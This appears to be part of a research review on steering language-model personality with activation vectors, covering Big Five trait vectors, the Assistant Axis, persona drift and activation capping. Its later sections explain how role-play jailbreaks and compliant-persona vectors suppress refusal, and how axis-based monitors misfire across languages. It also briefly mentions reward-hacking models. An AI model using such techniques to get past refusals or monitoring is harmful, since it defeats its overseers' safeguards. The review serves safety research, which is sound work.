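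The mean-difference vectors had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons on the open-ended situations, while none of the four regression-based vectors exceeded 2.1%. This doesn't show that averaging beats regression, because the regression vectors came from different activations, recorded when the model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it. A difference of means computed from those same activations had the strongest effect in only 1.2% of comparisons, so most of the advantage seems to come from using whole statements. The scoring may also have favored the mean-difference vectors, because the classifier that graded the answers was trained on the same statements that produced them.

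Blas and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge for the final comparison with prompting. The mean-difference vectors beat an established personality prompt in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the vector with the prompt beat either one alone in 13 of the 14. An earlier study, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), had found that prompting worked better. Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal to their wider search for the right strength, which is consistent with how large the best strength for Gemma was.

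To check whether a trait grows in proportion to steering strength, they also measured it at ten evenly spaced strengths and fitted a straight line. $R^2$, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on the line, was at least 0.75 in 96% of cases, at least 0.85 in 89% and at least 0.95 in 48%. The lowest cutoff isn't very informative, since a trait that stayed flat for the first five strengths and then jumped to its maximum would still get 0.76. The middle cutoff is more convincing, and it suggests that steering these models usually changes a trait gradually rather than all at once. The questionnaire answers were less orderly. For example, they showed no consistent best layer for steering, whereas the open-ended answers generally responded most to steering near the middle of the network.

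### When one trait moves another

Steering one trait also changed other traits. Where the trends were at least roughly linear, the average absolute correlation between the steered trait and the other four was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Qwen3-1.7B. These correlations measure how consistently the other traits changed with the steered one, so even a trait that barely changed could have a high correlation.

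Some spillover would be natural, because the Big Five aren't fully independent in people either. In the two-factor "Big Two" model, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism go together as "stability", and extraversion and openness go together as "plasticity". This predicts four relations between pairs of traits. Blas and colleagues counted a match only if steering either trait in a pair, in both directions, shifted the other as predicted. They found matches in 24 of the 52 combinations of model and relation (46.15%).

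That percentage is hard to interpret alone because the rate expected by chance depends on how the four signs are related. If they were independent coin flips, all four would match about 6% of the time, but if they always agreed with each other, they would match 50% of the time. The separate relations are more informative. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in 10 of 13 models, and neuroticism and agreeableness moved in opposite directions in nine. Extraversion and openness moved together in only four, and the predicted opposition between neuroticism and conscientiousness appeared in one.

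Human psychology is therefore a poor guide to the side effects of steering. A developer who makes a model calmer can't assume that it will also become more careful. The mismatch is also a reason to doubt that a Big Five profile means the same thing for a model as for a person, because some of what we learn about a person from a profile comes from the links between traits.

The Big Two summarizes differences between people, while the experiment pushed one trait at a time inside one model, so the results don't show that the models have learned a mistaken picture of human personality. Similarly, making someone anxious for an afternoon wouldn't necessarily reproduce the correlations found across a population. Han and colleagues did find a human-like pattern in questionnaire answers, which are closer to what psychologists compare. Chat models' self-reported self-control rose with conscientiousness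 and fell with neuroticism.

*PERSONA* has the most detailed results on spillover. Its team used the automated pipeline to compute a separate vector for each end of the five scales, then steered Qwen2.5-7B at four strengths. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| Trait | End of scale | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | High openness | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
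| Consistent | Low openness | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | High conscientiousness | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | Low conscientiousness | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | High extraversion | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | Low extraversion | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | High agreeableness | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | Low agreeableness | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
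| Nervous | High neuroticism | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | Low neuroticism | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Dependability and calm were already near the maximum, so they could barely rise. Carelessness rose by 81 points at the first step. Self-interest barely changed, which the team attributes to safety training. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3 8B is also a safety-trained chat model, and it scored 4.75 out of 5 on a different test when steered toward antagonism, which is at the same end of the agreeableness scale as self-interest.

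Some pairs of trait vectors are far from perpendicular, although the team calls the vectors "approximately orthogonal", meaning nearly at right angles. Calm and dependable have a cosine similarity of 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. The similarity is 0.64 for outgoing and careless, 0.60 for nervous and careless, and −0.71 for calm and careless. The team thinks these overlaps reflect stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable.

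The team tested for independence by holding the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varying the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Results were similar at four neighboring layers. These two traits seem separable, but the team tested only this pair, and it isn't one of the pairs that overlap heavily.

In another experiment, the team steered with the nervous vector and also measured carelessness. At strength 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. The rise in carelessness is surprisingly small. If the two vectors are about equally long, a cosine of 0.60 means that two units of the nervous vector move the activation as far along the careless direction as 1.2 units of the careless vector. One unit of the careless vector raised carelessness to 83.8, but two units of the nervous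 vector raised it to only 18.2. Most of what the two vectors share therefore doesn't make answers careless, unless the rest of the nervous vector counteracts it.

Even after Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) adjusted their Big Five vectors to be exactly at right angles in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steering one trait still affected others. The adjustment also sometimes weakened the intended effect. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, had found that forcing the directions apart substantially reduced their effect. Spillover depends on what later layers do with the vectors as well as on their cosine similarity, which is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' finding that the angle between vectors didn't predict which pairs of traits would combine.

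The difference in method helps explain why Frising and Balcells found near-right angles between trait directions while *PERSONA* found overlaps. Regression finds a direction that predicts one trait's score, and that direction can leave out features that several traits share. A difference of means keeps those features, so the calm vector may include some of what makes answers sound organized. Researchers may therefore be able to measure the five traits separately in a model but not change them separately.

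Vectors for other sets of traits can overlap much more. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) computed vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including persistence and deference to the user. All five mainly made the model act more independently. The persistence vector had an effect of 0.52 standard deviations on persistence but 1.29 on autonomy.

### Questionnaire answers or behavior

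The agent study measured these effects by counting the model's tool calls. Steering with the autonomy vector cut questions to the user from 78% of calls to 5% and raised code execution from zero to 48%. Vectors can therefore change what a model does as well as how it describes itself, at least for agentic traits.

Open-ended answers now provide fairly good evidence for Big Five directions. *PERSONA* turned a 44-item questionnaire into situations, such as having a job interview the next morning, and had a judge rate the model's responses. Adding and subtracting vectors mostly moved the ratings as expected. In a separate check on 200 responses, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.91 with the average of three human experts' ratings.

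Steering also affected behavior that personality questionnaires don't cover. On a set of harmful requests, unsteered Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers 25.3% of the time. The rate rose to 29.8% with the "inventive" vector and fell to 20.5% with the opposite vector, "consistent". These changes are modest and come from one small model, but they show that steering toward a harmless-sounding trait may affect safety.

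Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested the gap between self-description and behavior most directly. They steered an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using latents from a sparse autoencoder instead of dense vectors. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one from each end of the scale, and looked for latents that were active much more often on one side. They then steered with these candidates and kept one latent per trait that visibly changed the model's answers. The chosen latents still distinguished the two sides after they reworded the pairs.

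Next, the model had to advise users in realistic situations, explain its reasoning and choose between options that reflected different personalities. The unsteered model chose the extraverted option 45% of the time, and steering raised this to 66% or lowered it to 40%. For neuroticism, steering raised the share from 21% to 44% or lowered it to 10%. The share for openness hardly changed, at 54% and 52%. At least 94% of the answers remained usable in every case, so garbled answers don't explain the shifts.

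Difference-of-means vectors did worse in this test. The neuroticism vector raised the share of neurotic choices to 93%, but only 14% of the answers were coherent enough to count. Steering in either direction with the extraversion vector reduced extraverted choices. The comparison was probably unfair to these vectors, because the researchers added each one at the layer where they had found the best latent and at a fixed strength from earlier work. Blas and colleagues instead searched for the best layer and strength for every model.

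Zhang and colleagues also tested the steered model's social skills. Steering toward agreeableness improved anger management but lowered performance on several tasks that required getting things done. Steering toward neuroticism weakened rule-following. The researchers matched these results to findings about people, but with so many skills and such a large literature, some matches would be likely by chance.

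All these tests still measure written responses to described situations. Han and colleagues used tasks closer to actual conduct, such as whether a model gives in to a user, but they changed personality with prompts. A natural next experiment would be to repeat their tasks with trait vectors. Even with trait vectors, the Big Five may be too broad for precise control. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* used Big Five descriptions in prompts to change how much risk an agent took. These descriptions produced a narrower range of risk-taking than direct statements about risk did, and they also changed how the agent learned.

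### Where personality appears in the network

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, AIES, 2025) compared the layers of three chat models with 32 layers each. The models read statements that either fit a trait or didn't, and the researchers measured how far apart the two groups of activations were at each layer. Large differences appeared only in the final third of the layers.

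In Llama 3 8B, the distance between the groups grew from about 0.4 at the second layer to about 27 at the last, probably in large part because activations get larger as they pass through a network. A measure of separation that ignores scale rose much less, from between 0.50 and 0.64 to about 0.8. In the last layer, 312 of the activation's 4,096 entries (7.6%) were important for all five traits, and each trait had between 62 and 209 entries that were important only for it.

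Steering, however, tends to work best in earlier layers. Blas and colleagues got the strongest effects around the middle of the network, and *PERSONA* got them at layer 20 of 28. Zhang and colleagues selected latents in layers 6 to 13 of 32. One likely reason is that after a change near the end, few layers remain to turn it into different behavior. Cintas and colleagues also recorded the models reading other people's statements and didn't intervene, so their results show where a model can distinguish an extravert's words from an introvert's. Those may not be the layers that determine how outgoing its own answer will be.

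## The Assistant Axis: locating a model's default character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) locates a model's default character, the assistant that answers when no other character is requested, among the characters the model could play. It does this by comparing the default with hundreds of role-played characters in three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Trait directions, which describe a character one quality at a time, don't show this position.

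### A vector for each role

The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle, ghost and hive, and to write five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The team chose questions that would bring out differences in character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. The team also collected 1,200 answers from each model as itself, using four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and no system prompt.

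An LLM judge separated full role-play, in which the model never mentions being an AI, from partial role-play, in which it still calls itself an AI but takes on some of the role. For each role, the team averaged the middle-layer activations of the two kinds of answer separately and kept an average if it was based on at least ten answers. Each of these averages is a *role vector*, so a role can have up to two. Gemma ended up with 448 vectors, Qwen with 463 and Llama with 377. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) later rebuilt the vectors for the smaller OLMo-3-7B under a stricter rule that required at least 50 fully in-character answers for every role.

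### Persona space

Hundreds of vectors with thousands of entries each are impossible to inspect by eye, so Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose a biologist measures the length, width and weight of a thousand fish. The three numbers mostly rise and fall together, so one direction, size, accounts for most of the differences between the fish. PCA finds such directions automatically. The first component is the direction along which the points are most spread out:

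$$u_1 = \underset{\|u\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_i \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot u\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is a role vector, $\bar r$ is the average role vector, and $u$ is any vector of length 1. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all earlier ones.

Four components accounted for 70% of the variance (the total spread) among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The team calls the space these components span *persona space*. Beckmann and Butlin describe it as remarkably low-dimensional, which fits Gemma better than Llama. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects things like topic and sentence structure.

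The first component had bards, tricksters, bohemians and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The activation spaces of two models can't be compared directly, so the team measured how closely each role vector aligned with the component in each model, then correlated the results between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair.

Later components were less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective minds, such as swarm and hive, to individuals, such as teenager and procrastinator. In Gemma, it ran from informal roles, such as bartender, to systematic ones, such as theorist. These labels are the team's interpretation of the lists, and nobody tested them by steering with the later components.

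### The default assistant at the edge

Lu and colleagues then projected the average default answer onto each of the top ten components. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from the nearest end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end on the other nine. The PCA hadn't included the default answers, so the method didn't force them to one end.

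However, some of the role vectors came from partial role-play, in which the model still identifies as an AI. Because there were only 275 roles, at least 188 of Qwen's vectors and 102 of Llama's must be of this kind. Some of the spread along the first component may therefore come from the difference between partial and full role-play.

The team defined the Assistant Axis itself more simply, as a difference of means at each layer $\ell$:

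$$A_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} v_{r,\ell}$$

The first term is the average activation of the default answers, $R$ is the set of fully role-played characters, and $v_{r,\ell}$ is the vector for role $r$. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models.

They prefer the difference of means because the first component doesn't always have this meaning. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, it failed to separate assistant-like roles from the others, and the default didn't sit at either end. This failure also limits the main finding. A difference of means will produce an axis in any model whose default differs at all from its average role. Only the PCA can show that being like the assistant is the *main* way a model's characters differ, and it did so in three of the four models.

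The axis is easy to reproduce. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it in Qwen 3 32B from a random 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two of their own runs. So the exact choice of roles from the list hardly matters, although a list with fewer roles like ghost and leviathan might give a different axis.

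### Steering away from the assistant

To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. A model playing one of these roles usually still identifies itself as an AI. The team steered the models along the axis at a middle layer and asked them questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?"

When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When it was steered away from the assistant persona, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When it was steered further, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to the god of the code.

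All three models took on new identities more often as the steering got stronger, but the identities differed:

- Qwen was the most likely to become human, with invented birthplaces and careers.
- Gemma rarely became human and preferred nonhuman identities, often with names that suited software.
- Llama was the most likely to leave the assistant behind, and split about evenly between human and nonhuman identities.

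At the highest steering strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. Llama, playing a planner, gave its name as Ka'zion. Lu and colleagues suggest that this voice is the average of many role-played characters. It could also result from pushing activations outside their normal range. The team compared the axis with the first principal component, which had similar effects, but a random vector of equal size would have been a better test of that second explanation.

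The axis can also steer base models. The team took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant led the base models to describe more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", they listed agreeable traits, such as friendly and kind, more often. This fits the persona selection model, since the assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters from pre-training.

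### The drift experiment

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to follow a model's character through a conversation. They had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each play the user in 100 conversations per domain. The four domains were coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The conversations lasted up to 15 turns. Each simulated user had a backstory and a topic. One, for example, was a perfectionist graduate student who felt paralyzed by an advisor's feedback. The model under test had no system prompt. At each turn, the team averaged the activations of its answer and projected the average onto the axis.

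In coding conversations, all three models stayed near the assistant end. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they ended up much further away, whichever model played the user. Philosophy had a larger effect than therapy on Llama. Writing was the most stable domain for Llama, but Gemma moved away from the assistant end in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

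The team calls this movement *persona drift*. It matters because answers far from the assistant end were more often harmful. But we can't infer from the experiment how common drift is among real users. The simulated user was told that it was playing a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior". One of the philosophy users was a media artist who treated conversations with AI as collaborative world-building. People checked that the transcripts sounded natural, but this doesn't show that such conversations are common.

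### Whether the model drifts

In its summary of the research, Anthropic writes that therapy and philosophy conversations make models "steadily drift" away from the assistant. This wording suggests that a process inside the model builds up from turn to turn, but one of the paper's results points to a simpler explanation.

Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that summarize a text's meaning. They then used regression to predict from each message where the model's next answer would fall on the axis and how far that would be from its previous answer. The latest message explained more than half the variance in position ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but only 10% of the variance in the change since the last turn ($R^2 = 0.10$).

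A made-up conversation shows why the difference matters. The user asks one coding question and then sends three equally sad messages. In one imaginary model, each message *sets* the position, while in the other, each message *pushes* it down from wherever it was.

| Turn | User's message | Message sets the position | Message pushes the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Sad | 4 | 8 |
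| 3 | Sad | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Sad | 4 | 4 |

Both models start at 10 and end at 4. In the first, the position after a sad message is always 4, so the changes are −6, 0 and 0. The latest message therefore predicts position perfectly but change badly. In the second, each sad message changes the position by −2, but the resulting position could be 8, 6 or 4. The published results look much more like the first model.

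The smooth downward curves are consistent with this. If users' messages become gradually more emotional, a model that responds only to the latest message will also move gradually. And if the drop in each conversation is sudden but comes at a different turn, the average over 100 conversations will still decline smoothly.

The regression isn't conclusive, though. It pooled all four domains, and a single message usually reveals whether a conversation is about code or grief, so part of the high $R^2$ may reflect differences between domains. The user also writes each message in reply to the model's last answer, so the message contains some of the conversation's history, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would send the same message after different conversations.

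If the latest message matters most, a long conversation isn't risky just because it is long, and an ordinary request should quickly return the model to its assistant character. One of the paper's case studies partly supports this. Qwen was playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. Its projection fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations. But Qwen returned to the assistant's usual range only after several such requests, so the earlier turns seem to have had some influence too.

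### Evidence from longer conversations

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to running the better test. They collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents, some lasting thousands of steps. They copied the context at various points, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. Models tended to say they had no preferences after filler, but were more likely to pick Python after real coding work.

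In all 57 sessions, a judge rated the answers of Qwen 3 32B, one of the three models Lu and colleagues studied, as less assistant-like after real work, by an average of 0.47 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The last message was the same in both cases, so the earlier conversation affected the answers. Lu and colleagues had found that coding kept Qwen near the assistant end, but they measured its answers to the coding questions themselves.

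However, in the main test, on Claude Sonnet 5, the shift appeared within the first tenth of a session and then shrank slightly. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had nearly the same effect. The model seems to be adjusting to the kind of text it is given more than gradually losing its character. In one session examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by the first step and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, so any buildup was short.

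The size of the shift is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, one judge found an average shift of 0.17 points away from the assistant, while another found 0.12 points toward it. The judges agreed more on which models shifted most. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing. The measure is also narrow, since a model that says it likes Python can still be acting as an assistant.

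Ding and colleagues then steered Qwen along the published axis to undo the shift. The projection moved back toward its normal value, but the answers didn't become more assistant-like, and the judge's score fell, if anything. They tried only one layer and four strengths (including zero), so a different setting might have worked. Still, restoring a normal projection doesn't guarantee normal behavior. A short reminder in the conversation worked much better, restoring the usual answers in nearly every model. This is consistent with recent messages being important, but the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, so it partly dictated the answers.

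Conversations between two models show how drift could happen even if each answer depended only on the latest message. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates started out alike, then moved toward end regions that differed from model to model, even when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. These regions are based on the meaning of the text, not internal activations, so they aren't positions on the Assistant Axis. But because each answer becomes the next message, a small tendency can grow over the conversation. The same could happen with a person, if a slightly mystical answer leads them to ask a more mystical question.

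The pattern may also differ between models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found latents that separate the detached assistant from a model immersed in a role or story, a state they named Immersive Simulation Mode. Strong emotion from the user sometimes triggered this state without a request for role-play, and the assistant became theatrical. Llama moved into it over several turns but Gemma entered it at once, so "drift" may describe Llama well and Gemma poorly.

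### Whether there is one assistant

Danilov and colleagues compared Gemma's latents in three settings: answering as itself, playing one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and writing a story. At the middle layer, the assistant and the roles had 44 latents in common, but the assistant and the stories had only seven. A role-played dog seems to be the assistant with a dog's manner added, while a dog in a story seems to be mostly a separate character. Four roles in one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that two characters equally far along the axis could retain quite different amounts of the assistant.

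The Assistant Axis also varies with language. Yoo and colleagues translated their prompts and computed a separate axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 30 other languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so noise doesn't explain its low value. Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one (a rank correlation of 0.774). Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621, even though a Chinese company built the model.

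Some of the difference may come from the method. GPT-5.6 Sol did the translations, and no person checked them. Qwen also played its roles fully in 82% of answers in the best-resourced languages but only 38% in the least-resourced ones. The overall trends still held when the team used every answer.

These differences matter for anyone who uses the axis for monitoring or for activation capping, Lu and colleagues' proposed method for keeping a model's projection above a set value. When Yoo and colleagues applied the threshold set for English, the average default answer fell below it in all 30 other languages. A monitor calibrated only in English would flag ordinary answers in Swahili, or even Spanish, as departures from the assistant.

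## Role-play jailbreaks and what they change inside the model

Some users deliberately move a model away from its assistant character. In a persona-modulation jailbreak, which Rusheb Shah and colleagues described in 2023, the user has the model play a character who would comply with requests the assistant refuses. Lu and colleagues used these jailbreaks to test whether the Assistant Axis affects safety as well as style.

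The test used 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, sampled from Shah's dataset and covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it. An LLM judge scored the answers and agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

Steering the models toward the assistant sharply reduced the harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. When playing an extremist, Llama normally endorsed sabotage against polluting companies, but after steering it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering away from the assistant made harmful answers slightly more common, though they were already very common without steering.

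Yoo and colleagues found a similar effect with a different persona prompt, which they translated into nine languages. Strong steering toward the assistant reduced how often Qwen 3 32B gave clear, useful help with harmful requests, from 51.1% to 22.9%.

### Distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful answers in the next turn. In the first turn of each conversation, the model took on one of 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. The researchers projected the first answer onto the axis and compared the result with the share of second answers that were harmful.

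The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Harmful answers very rarely followed first answers near the assistant end, but distant roles varied a lot in how often they gave harmful answers. For example, the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

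A projection can't distinguish these two characters because it measures only one direction. Any role vector $r$ splits into a part along the axis $v$ (here scaled to length 1) and a part at right angles to it:

$$r = (r \cdot v)\,v + r_\perp$$

Suppose the axis runs east to west on a map, with the assistant far to the east. The angel and the demon could both be 10 km west of the assistant, one to the north and the other to the south. Their components along the axis would be equal, and everything that makes one kind and the other cruel would be in $r_\perp$. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible. Which traits the model takes on depends on the character.

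The correlation alone doesn't show that position causes harmful answers, because the role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question was asked and could have affected the answer in some other way. The steering test is better evidence of a causal effect because it changed the activations without changing the prompt.

### What happens to refusal

A role-play prompt might work by hiding from the model that a request is harmful. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found evidence against this. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then computed the difference of means between the two sets. This gave a contrast $r$ for plain requests and a contrast $\delta$ for the same requests inside a role-play prompt. Their score measures how much of the original contrast survives:

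$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. They measured it both over the words of the request and over the tokens that introduce the model's answer.

In three models, when role-play had turned a refusal into some other answer, the score in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but little of that distinction remained where the answer began. When the model kept refusing despite the role-play, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the distinction was lost in those cases too, so its loss doesn't fully determine whether a model refuses.

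Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing part of the contrast back at the start of the answer. In the best settings, the models refused every request, but the team had computed the correction from those same requests. A related edit, tested on new requests, also reduced harmful answers, but it raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, at least, the edit seems to have increased refusal in general more than it restored the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

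In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a vector for a compliant character and added it to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the steered answers were garbled or only partly harmful, so the model often gave no real help even when it didn't refuse. When the researchers removed the compliant direction again, the refusal rate returned to 96.8%.

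That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and Li removed the direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which mostly undid their own edit. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they removed a random direction there instead. They conclude that a persona blocks refusal after the model has already computed it. But they added the persona fairly late in the network, so it couldn't have affected earlier layers, whereas a role-play prompt might.

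Their measurements also suggest a limit to what the Assistant Axis can detect. The compliant direction had a cosine similarity with the axis of only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a model could become much more compliant along this direction while its projection on the axis moved slightly toward the assistant.

Strengthening refusal may not be enough if a persona can override it. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), strengthening the refusal direction in Mistral-7B raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. In another test, the change increased the number of answers that began with a refusal disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200, but 28 answers explicitly disclaimed and then complied. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time when the researchers both strengthened refusal and suppressed a persona direction, compared with 38.0% when they only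 strengthened refusal and 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona direction.

Persona attacks can also show up on trait vectors, as they can on GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model fine-tuned to have an evil character. When jailbreaks that matched this character succeeded, the answers had high projections on the "evil" vector, while answers to direct harmful requests that failed stayed near the baseline. However, this compares harmful answers with failed attempts, so some of the difference may come from the content of the answers rather than the character that produced them.

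### The model's picture of its user

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied how the user's apparent character, rather than the model's own role, affects refusal in Llama 2 13B. They computed vectors for selfish, altruistic, law-abiding and other kinds of user, and tested these vectors on 100 harmful requests reworded to be less blatant. The rewording made about a tenth of the requests harmless.

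The unsteered model answered 39% of the requests. Subtracting the "selfish user" vector raised this to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector increased the rate by only 7.7%, or about three requests. Describing the user in words worked less well. Of the well-meaning traits, only curiosity significantly increased the answer rate, perhaps because the model gives little weight to users who vouch for themselves.

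To find out why the vectors worked, the team fed the altered activations back into the model and had it describe the user's motives. Subtracting the selfish vector made these descriptions more charitable. When the request was to write misinformation, the model said the user wanted a fictional study as an exercise in critical thinking. So the intervention may work partly by changing how the model interprets the request.

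The team also found that vectors more similar to the refusal vector tended to have larger effects on refusal. The selfish vector, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with it. The absolute values are hard to interpret because all the vectors came from yes-or-no questions, and vectors built from "Yes" answers resembled each other regardless of meaning. The ranking is more informative, since the average similarity was 0.59.

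Llama 2 is an old model, and these effects may be weaker in newer ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 demographic personas on 16 models and found that the personas affected refusals less in more capable models. But it measured mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, so harmful requests could show a different pattern. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a persona can be safe when prompted but unsafe when steered, so a trait's name isn't a reliable guide to its safety.

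### Activation capping

Steering toward the assistant changes every token by the same amount, including tokens where the model is already behaving as the assistant. Anthropic notes that this constant push could harm a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed *activation capping*, which pushes only when the projection is too low:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

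Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ on $v$, and $\tau$ is the cap. If the projection is already at least $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the minimum is the negative number $\langle h, v\rangle - \tau$, and subtracting it adds $\tau - \langle h, v\rangle$ units of $v$. Because $v$ has length 1, each unit raises the projection by exactly 1, so the new projection is

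$$\langle h, v\rangle + (\tau - \langle h, v\rangle) = \tau$$

Suppose the projection is 1 and the cap is 3. The minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and the projection rises to 3. If the projection is 5, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change.

The name is a little misleading because this "cap" is a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies the technique to models that game their tasks, uses "floor" for a lower limit and "cap" for an upper one.

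The formula also leaves $r_\perp$ unchanged at the layer where it acts. That may be why Qwen, when capped, still played the information broker in the insider-trading conversation, even though it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

### Choosing the cap and testing it

Lu and colleagues chose $\tau$ from the projections of 912,000 answers that the models gave as the assistant and as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th best balanced safety and ability, and it was close to the default assistant's average projection.

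A cap set at the assistant's own average would adjust many ordinary answers, because many of them must fall below that average. This makes the method less selective than Anthropic's description suggests, which says it intervenes only when activations leave their normal range.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The team reports capping results for these two models but not for Gemma.

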